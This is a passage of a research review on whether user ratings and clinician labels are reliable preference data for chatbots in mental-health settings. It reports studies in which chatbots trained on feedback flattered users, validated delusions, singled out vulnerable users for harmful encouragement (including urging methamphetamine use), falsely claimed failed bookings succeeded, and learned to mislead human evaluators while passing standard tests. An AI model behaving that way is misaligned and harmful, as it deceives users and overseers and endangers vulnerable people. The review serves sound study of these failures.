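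Tahseen's new term adds little when a chatbot endorses a delusion. Jafari and colleagues already include colluding with delusions among the harmful replies they test for. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) borrows another psychiatric term, for a delusion shared by two people, to describe feedback loops between chatbots and users' mental health. Tahseen's term is more useful for preference data, where the harm can begin with an account that everyone involved accepts in good faith.

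The theories of hidden context and partial observation pose a harder challenge, because they already describe unreliable input, with proofs. They don't specify which hidden facts matter or when a developer should suspect them. Psychiatrists already know some of the circumstances that slant people's accounts, such as the threat of detention. Tahseen acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that using this knowledge in preference labelling makes a chatbot safer.

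## Whether users approve of answers that are bad for them

Tahseen's worry about collusion matters most if people reward a chatbot for accepting what they say even when doing so is against their interests. If people usually approve of answers that are good for them, developers can train on their approval with fairly little risk.

### The case for trusting approval

Users know things that developers and raters don't, such as what they were trying to do, what they have already tried and whether an answer fits their lives. A developer who sets a user's approval aside has to judge her interests some other way, without having met her. Users can also approve of answers that disagree with them. Many people pay a demanding coach, or go back to a friend because the friend is blunt, and they could reward the same quality in a chatbot.

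Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, criticize training on approval but think it works well when people can judge success at once, as they can with working code. They object to it for advice about relationships, moral choices and long-term goals, where what people want to hear often differs from what helps them. They point out that a trained therapist does not accept every story a client tells. But they also warn that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist and disengage, so they propose an optional mode that users can overrule.

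If users' approval is a fair guide to the quality of even this kind of advice, people should rate flattery no higher than honest disagreement, or at least rate it lower once they notice it.

### What preference data reward

In the best-known early test, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had released. They labelled the answers for features such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred when the others stayed the same. Truthfulness and agreement with the user's views both raised it. Agreement was consistently among the most predictive features, but whether it ranked first depended on how they set up the analysis. They also found that people sometimes preferred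 a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

The crowdworkers in this dataset held the conversations themselves, so the views in question were largely their own. But preferring an answer that agrees with the user is harmless when the agreement is there because the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore re-examined the Anthropic data, along with data from Community Alignment and from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models' answers. Its grader took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites earlier work on four datasets, in which preferred answers were only slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones.

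These results are consistent with a pressure towards agreement that is strong in some kinds of conversation and absent or reversed in others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* lists the subject, the validity of the claim, the user's openness and the labelling procedure among the factors that affect this pressure. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to what raters reward when someone describes a quarrel or a suspicion.

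Reward models don't always learn to favour sycophancy either. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked language models to comment on poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion, and GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. A model that ignores the user's opinion should be about equally likely to comment more positively than it did with no opinion, whether the user liked or disliked the poem. Starling-LM, an openly available chatbot, did so 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it.

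The researchers tested the reward model used to train Starling-LM. They had another chatbot write up to 32 comments on each poem and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. Surprisingly, choosing from more comments made the feedback less sycophantic. With a different reward model, UltraRM, it made the feedback more sycophantic.

Papadatos and Freedman offer two explanations. Starling's reward model may have avoided a human bias because it learned only from AI-generated preferences, whereas UltraRM learned from a mixture of human and synthetic ones. Alternatively, Starling's reward model may have been too small to learn the pattern, with 7 billion parameters to UltraRM's 13 billion. The first explanation would mean that a reward model need not favour flattery, but it would make human labels look worse. It is doubtful, however, because the model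 that generated Starling's preferences was itself prone to sycophancy.

### Ratings of advice about personal conflicts

Preference datasets record which answer people chose but not how it affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, whether or not it agrees with a particular claim. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers that they did what was right for them, the model flatters the user even though it contradicts them.

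They first measured how common this is in 11 models, including GPT-4o and several from Meta's Llama 3 family. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often" than humans, seems to be an average gap in percentage points, since the Reddit posts were chosen so that the human rate was zero. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the rates may no longer hold.

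The effects on people should go out of date less quickly. In three preregistered experiments, 2,405 adults in the United States received either a sycophantic response, which endorsed their behaviour, or one that disapproved of it. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from one of those Reddit posts and read a single reply. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

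| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the response | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

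People gave higher marks to the responses that left them less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received the disapproving version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because sycophantic responses were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

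Participants also often failed to recognise the sycophancy, describing the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. Those who thought the models more objective were more strongly affected. People trusted a reply less when they were told that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but this did not reduce the reply's influence on their judgement.

The difference in ratings is modest. In the live chat, the published confidence interval implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normal, there would be about a 59% chance that a random user of the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher than a random user of the other chatbot rated theirs. Many people evidently valued the critical version. No participant saw both versions and chose between them, so the experiments do not directly show which one people would prefer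 side by side.

The experiments also leave open whether people like flattery or merely dislike disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Someone who had been blaming themselves unfairly would be right to feel better about their conduct afterwards, but Cheng and colleagues would have counted that as a distortion. The harm is clearer in the imagined dilemmas, where a crowd had already judged the behaviour wrong, but there the participants had nothing personal at stake.

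*Science*, which published the paper, later printed a letter in reply. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* says the experiments established a causal link between how developers align models and how people then behave, but adds that questions of method and interpretation remain. The causal claim is slightly overstated, because the experiments varied the responses people received, not how the models were trained. They show how flattery affects people and how people rate it, but not what caused it.

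### Thumbs on Claude conversations

The experiments lasted minutes and took place at the researchers' request. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at ordinary use of Claude instead. (The first author, then at Anthropic, also led the 2023 work on preference data.) They were looking for disempowerment, by which they mean that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for this, in three forms:

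- **Reality distortion potential:** the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that a government plot exists.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgement to the chatbot, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions that involve their values, such as what to write to a partner.

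One Claude model screened about 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, and a larger one graded the relevant ones as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness, but in under 1% of those about software. In the cases of reality distortion, the chatbot mostly validated what users already believed rather than inventing false claims, and users rarely tested those beliefs against reality.

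The team examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the sample average. This held for all three forms and in every subject area.

The team then looked for signs that the potential had been realised. Ratings were again above average when users appeared to have taken on false beliefs, but well below average when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values. This difference comes partly from how the team identified the cases. It used remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied people make, to identify adopted beliefs, and expressions of regret, which dissatisfied people make, to identify actions against users' values. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence that people approve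 of an answer until they discover that it harmed them, which is close to what Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest.

The main comparison has several other limitations. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up might have rewarded a useful paragraph unrelated to the distortion. The users who gave ratings were self-selected. Those who disliked being flattered may have left before the conversation developed far enough to be classified as distorting. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

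A conversation with potential for harm also did not necessarily harm the user. The comparison pools moderate and severe cases, and the moderate ones appear to be much more numerous. In the December sample, roughly 1,100 of the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential were severe. Someone who regularly asks a chatbot what to say in a difficult message may be getting the help they want. Still, ratings did not fall below average, as they should have if users generally noticed these patterns and disliked them.

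Anthropic's own reward model favored disempowering replies less than its users did. The team wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and applied best-of-N sampling with a model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. A reward model trained on more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can therefore avoid favoring these replies as users do, although this one did little to reduce them.

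### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of what happened when it gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It described signals such as these ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. In the second account, from 2 May, OpenAI wrote more specifically that it had introduced the extra reward based on these ratings alongside other changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

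Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish tests that separated their effects, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

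According to OpenAI, the resulting model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The checks before release mostly missed this. Results were generally good in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

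The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the fault, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If those ratings had pushed the model towards agreeing with users, a test that counted them would tend to score the result as an improvement. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

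The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode also provides some evidence that users do not always approve of flattering answers. User feedback was among the signals that OpenAI monitored over that weekend, so users may have helped expose the problem that their ratings had helped create. People can like a flattering answer at first but tire of flattery when it is repeated. OpenAI first responded by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is consistent with this explanation.

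### Users who notice flattery and resent it

Some users do notice sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They read the relevant discussions to identify themes and estimated how common each theme was by counting words associated with it.

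Many users recognised sycophancy from stock phrases, such as an opening line that praised the question. Others tested for it, including one who gave the chatbot weak start-up ideas and found that it supported them all. Some pretended to be a different person, put the same prompt to a rival model, or rephrased a question to see whether the answer would change to suit them. Those who were annoyed wrote instructions telling the chatbot to be critical.

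Noshin and colleagues estimated from a rough word count that about 9% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy. This share can't be generalized to all users, because the team had searched for posts with 73 terms related to sycophancy, and people who complain on a forum are unusually attentive. It does show that approval of flattery is far from universal. The methods people used to detect sycophancy also suggest that detection works when they already know the right answer. A user who knows that a business plan is bad can see that the praise is false, but someone who asks whether their partner is manipulating them usually has no known answer to compare with.

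Some experimental evidence suggests that obvious flattery backfires. Noshin and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots that agreed with people in a very friendly manner lost their trust because they seemed inauthentic. Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same effect in their first experiment. Sycophancy raised moral trust, meaning belief in the model's integrity, by an estimated 0.61 points, but a warm and human-like style reduced that gain by 0.57. If the first figure describes replies in the neutral style, as the other results suggest, warm flattery added almost no trust. It still shifted people's judgement of the conflict about as much as neutral flattery did, so users can be suspicious of flattery and still be swayed by it.

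No direct test in this evidence found that users preferred to be challenged. The closest result is that a sizeable minority in the live chats would probably have rated the disapproving chatbot higher. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues also note that people protested when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when a later version seemed cold. They attribute this partly to developers offering little between agreeing and refusing, so a user who dislikes coldness may still welcome a warm reply that disagrees.

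### What is known about people in distress

Most of this evidence concerns general users. Cheng and colleagues argue that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy, and their results held when they controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. But they asked ordinary adults about interpersonal conflicts, and did not test whether people with depression or psychosis rate flattery more highly than others do or are harmed more by it.

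In the Claude data, about 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. As vulnerability rose, conversations were more likely to have moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, and a larger share of those conversations showed signs that this had happened. Some of these users were hiding symptoms from a therapist or doctor, so they may have told the chatbot more. However, Sharma, McCain and colleagues compared thumbs ratings by the form of distortion, not by how vulnerable the user was. Their main result therefore does not establish that distressed people approve of harmful answers more often than others do.

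The researchers found that vulnerability became more common in rated conversations during 2025. People may have become more willing to confide, or vulnerable users may have made up a growing share of those who rate conversations. In either case, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings available for training came increasingly from people in difficulty.

On Reddit, users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often deliberately sought affirmation, and some said it helped them. Noshin and colleagues conclude that eliminating sycophancy altogether may be a mistake. However, the benefits they describe were self-reported by people who chose to post. Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use that found no discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health. Affirmation also didn't suit every user. One with anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied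 statistics about illnesses whenever asked and never questioned the request, which kept them in a spiral of worry.

Whether affirmation is good for someone in distress depends heavily on what the chatbot affirms. A grieving man who fears he failed his mother may need to hear that he did nothing wrong, and he is probably right to approve of that answer. Affirmation is most clearly dangerous when it supports a delusion. In some of the severe Claude conversations, users describing surveillance and persecution asked "am I crazy?", and the chatbot replied that their suspicions were confirmed. Most users who had acted on false beliefs still expressed belief in them rather than regret. Their approval was weak evidence that the answers had helped them, because delusion impairs the judgment needed to evaluate such answers.

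Anderson, Kumar and colleagues distinguish supporting a person from endorsing what the person believes. If a user believes the neighbours are spying on them, a good reply might say that this sounds frightening without agreeing that it is happening, while a bad reply might say that it sounds frightening and also agree. If the user gives the bad reply a thumbs-up, the label does not record whether they liked the sympathy or the agreement.

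## Whether training enlarges a small share of distorted feedback

Training pushes a chatbot towards whichever reply scores higher, so a small difference in score can become a large difference in behaviour. A small share of distorted labels can therefore do more harm than the slight harm it would do if the chatbot reproduced the mix of opinions in its labels.

### From a mild lean to a fixed habit

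The penalised objective that RLHF maximises has an exact best solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For two possible replies to the same message, it comes down to

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The odds are the probability of one reply divided by the probability of the other, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. In the invented example of the user who writes "I'm fine, just tired", 72% of the labels favoured reassurance over a question about the past few weeks, so reassurance scored 0.94 points higher. The table shows how often the trained chatbot would reassure rather than ask.

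| β | If it reassured half the time before training | If it reassured once in 1,000 times before training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 99.1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 93% |

Starting from even odds, a β of 1 gives about 2.6 reassuring replies for every question, the same proportion as in the labels. A β of 0.1 gives about 12,600 to 1, so the chatbot almost always reassures even though the labelers had only a mild preference for it. With no penalty, the chatbot would always side with the majority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) therefore proposes a different penalty, which makes the chatbot's replies match the proportions that the reward model implies.

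The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and a real run may stop well short of it. But choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts has a similar effect. If half of a chatbot's drafts reassure the user and half ask a question, and the reward model always scores reassurance higher, a question will be chosen from four drafts only when all four are questions, about 6% of the time.

Training enlarges any preference in the labels, whether or not they are distorted. With the hidden group's labels corrected, the preference for reassurance was still 63.5%. A β of 0.1 would turn that into odds of about 250 to 1, so the distorted labels hardly change what the chatbot does in that example.

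Distorted labels matter much more when users are almost evenly split. Suppose 52% of labels favour asking. With a β of 0.1, a chatbot that was equally likely to ask or reassure before training asks 69% of the time afterwards. If a tenth of users hide their distress and choose reassurance 90% of the time, the share of labels for asking falls by about four percentage points, to 47.8%, and the trained chatbot asks only 29% of the time, a drop of 40 points.

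Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, find that optimisation makes a chatbot agree more often with users' false beliefs when agreeing replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies. With mild optimisation, comparing the average scores of agreeing and other replies is enough to predict whether agreement will rise or fall. With strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if agreeing replies score lower on average. In their experiments, agreeing replies had the higher average score for a substantial fraction of prompts but not all, which fits the mixed evidence on whether reward models favour sycophancy.

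They also argue that the effect almost disappears when the starting model gives nearly the same kind of answer every time. This protection seems weaker than it sounds. In the last column of the table, a reply that the chatbot gave once in 1,000 times before training stays rare when β is 1 but becomes its usual reply when β is 0.1.

Training may enlarge biases other than sycophancy in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to changes in the rater's own state during labelling.

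### Reward overoptimisation

The examples above assume that the reward model reproduces the labels accurately. In practice it also makes its own mistakes, and heavy optimisation favours answers that score well because of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, called the result overoptimisation, meaning that past some point, raising the reward model's score makes the answers worse. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used one "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models on its labels, and then optimised against those.

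The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed a simple curve:

true gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and how much data it learned from. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Any further training leaves the chatbot worse than at the start.

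Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and might have made it worse.

The most recent work asks how far a developer can safely push with a given number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

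√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Extra labels therefore help slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 40%. The pattern held when they added random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

As with averaging, this tolerance applies to random errors but not to a bias that raters share. However, keeping the chatbot close to its starting point would limit the damage from a shared bias too.

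Meta's experiment with Love reactions shows something similar with real users. Han and colleagues compared three versions of their model in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each. Giving the predicted-Love score a small weight raised Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised them by 28%. The reward models' scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The chatbot's tone became more "bubbly", and optimizing too hard for the Love score could produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The Love model also sometimes penalized justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to limit the problem. Nobody tested whether the changes affected vulnerable users most.

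### Simulated therapy clients

Williams and colleagues tested this, although with simulated users. They argue that a small group of users can matter even when far outnumbered, because a chatbot can behave differently with different people.

In the "therapy-talk" setting, a user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking, theft or violence, and wants encouragement to continue the behavior. The chatbot also sees notes on the user's history and character, as if from earlier sessions, and writes a single reply. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the 76,800 openings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10.

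The chatbot was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and initially behaved well in this setting. In each round, the team collected conversations, treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on both groups with KTO. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to give it. The trained chatbot told one invented client, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, that his plan to take medicines from work and sell them to pay for tickets was clever.

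Williams and colleagues accept that this version is unrealistic, since many people seeking help would rather hear a hard truth, so they split the users into two groups. Only the "gameable" users, whose notes described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The notes for the other users described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

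The formula for the odds helps to explain this, because it applies separately to each prompt. If the notes reveal which group a user belongs to, the chatbot can learn different replies for each group, and ratings from the 98% don't override those from the 2%. Selecting extreme ratings may also have contributed. If the team drew the thumbs-up examples from all users together, and gameable users gave the highest ratings, that 2% could have supplied up to 32% of the examples. Voluntary ratings in a real product might be skewed in a similar way, since people with strong reactions are probably more likely to leave one.

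The team took a model trained on 10% gameable users and changed only the character traits in one client's notes. The client, a restaurant owner, had gone three days without methamphetamine and was tempted to use it to stay awake at work. When the team described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the chatbot told him to take some methamphetamine. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family, it warned him against a relapse and suggested other ways to cope.

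### Why the usual tests and fixes fell short

The team tested the trained models with two standard sycophancy tests and one for toxic language. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and whether it praises a poem, argument or piece of mathematics more when the user likes it. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. With 2% gameable users, the difference from the original model disappeared. A quiz question doesn't show that the user is dependent on the chatbot, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour.

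The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable warning of harmful advice either. When the researchers asked the chatbot to think in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

The team added safety data, made up of human preferences about harmful replies and including data from Anthropic, until it accounted for as much as 75% of the training examples. The harmful behaviour in therapy-talk largely remained, but scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have had more confidence in a model that was still dangerous.

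Filtering worked better but was far from reliable. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, screened each conversation and removed those it classified as harmful, regardless of the user's rating. This often reduced the harm, and none of the four versions was clearly best. In therapy-talk, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot could still learn to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

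Filtering backfired most clearly in a different setting, where the chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking tool failed. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Filtering stopped this lie, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter was poor at flagging this as a problem, even though it had the full record of the failed booking. The researchers did not report the same switch to subtler tactics in therapy-talk.

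### How far the results carry over to real users

Williams and colleagues assume that some people reward harmful encouragement, and their experiment shows what training does in that case. They acknowledge that it provides no evidence about how many such people there are, and claim only that the behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions. The thumbs-up rates in the Claude data make the assumption more believable, though they mostly concern milder behaviour.

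Writing "gullible" into a user's notes also seems to make targeting too easy. The team tried several alternatives:

- With the notes removed and only subtle differences between the users' messages, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but managed it after two.
- When the groups differed only in their favourite colour, it learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than in the original version.
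- When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to work out who was who from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The word "gullible" was therefore not essential, and any consistent difference between the two groups seems to be enough. But these versions used equal numbers of each group, so they do not show that a chatbot would learn to target a 2% minority without an explicit cue. If a user's only message is "I'm fine, just tired", the chatbot may have no cue. In that case it could not single out people who hide their depression this well, but it could still learn to reassure everyone.

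The experiment also trained on user ratings alone, whereas Meta and OpenAI combined such ratings with other rewards. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the chatbot usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Raters who hold the conversation themselves, as in Anthropic's early work, are an exception. The team found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but these too are small and old by 2026 standards.

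The closest follow-up supports the general worry more than the specific finding. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations with an AI therapist and varied the share of "biased" users, whose satisfaction scores could favour unethical replies. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the results and gave it a general test of deception. When they trained it only on the highest-rated conversations, the deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% when 10% of users were biased, 28.8% when 20% were, and 36.5% when all were.

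This test gives only thin evidence for Hu and colleagues' main claim, that 10% biased users is enough to make a model more dishonest. The test's subscores imply about 180 questions, so the rise from 27.9% to 30.5% comes from four or five answers, and part of it vanished at 20% biased users. A separate honesty test showed a larger effect after KTO, with the score falling from 48.0 to 41.4 points with only 5% biased users. Hu and colleagues did not examine whether the model singled out vulnerable people. They also used simulated users, explaining that recruiting truly biased people would be costly and raise privacy problems.

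No study with real users or a current leading model seems to have tested for targeting. A study with real users would be hard to run ethically, since it would mean training a chatbot on vulnerable people's approval and waiting to see whether it harmed them. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. They suggest that such training might have contributed, but the cases cannot establish that it did.

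Some users may also give false feedback deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of such feedback from ordinary users can be enough to spread incorrect information through a model's answers.

### When real raters approve of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs, then compared human evaluators' verdicts with the correct results. Training raised the evaluators' approval without making the answers more correct. The models had become better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, although nobody had set out to train them to do that.

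Williams and colleagues regard this as a conservative estimate of what could happen with user feedback, because outside evaluators reveal less about themselves that a model could exploit. This is plausible, but it is an argument by analogy. Someone who welcomes encouragement to drink may know it is bad advice, which is different from making a factual mistake by missing a bug in a program. The work is still cited. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites it alongside Williams's and Hu's papers as evidence that this kind of training can make models manipulative or dishonest.

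Wen and colleagues also tried training with a perfect reward, given only when the model's answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness went up, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, so evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and marked the answer "unsure". A developer who compared the two kinds of training by approval alone could easily have chosen the model that was right less often.

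## Whether clinicians give more reliable labels

Developers who distrust users' ratings often turn to clinicians. OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors on the ChatGPT update described in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Their work included writing ideal answers to mental health prompts and rating the safety of different models' answers.

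### The case for clinicians

Clinicians know things about mental illness that most users and crowdworkers don't. For example, they know that reassurance can keep obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) going. Someone with OCD may ask a chatbot again and again whether the front door is locked, and most people would think it kind to reassure them. One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* of a paper on chatbot safety points out that people who don't know the cognitive model of OCD typically offer reassurance by default.

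Clinicians also learn to question an account without dismissing the person giving it, and they know that patients often hide suicidal thoughts. A clinician rating someone else's conversation has no reason to be swayed by flattery aimed at the user. Developers may also not need many labels from clinicians. Jafari and colleagues cite work suggesting that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to tune a model for a specialised task, though each mistaken label does more damage in such a small set.

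None of this guarantees that two clinicians will give the same answer the same label.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues presented the most detailed test at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten ways a chatbot might do harm, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or colluding with delusions. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

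Three certified psychiatrists then spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales, practising on spare examples and discussing their disagreements. After that, each rated all 360 answers alone on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written them. The ICC in the table is for a single rater.

| Scale | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean score, psychiatrist A | Mean score, psychiatrist B | Mean score, psychiatrist C |
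|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
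| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, the usual minimum. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is still mediocre.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers concerning hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, self-harm and delusions, and least about answers concerning ADHD. The paper's abstract ranks suicide and self-harm first, but in its figures, scores deviated from their average slightly more for hallucinations (0.602 points) than for suicidal thoughts (0.598). The deviation for suicide was only 0.14 points larger than for ADHD on a five-point scale, though chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

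The team interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards and found three clinical outlooks:

- **Safety first:** Psychiatrist A asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that did no active harm even if they had little therapeutic value.
- **Engagement:** Psychiatrist B asked whether an answer would lead the person to seek help. A safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat and never try again.
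- **Cultural context:** Psychiatrist C wanted answers to allow for the user's culture and circumstances, and to state plainly that they came from an AI and not a professional.

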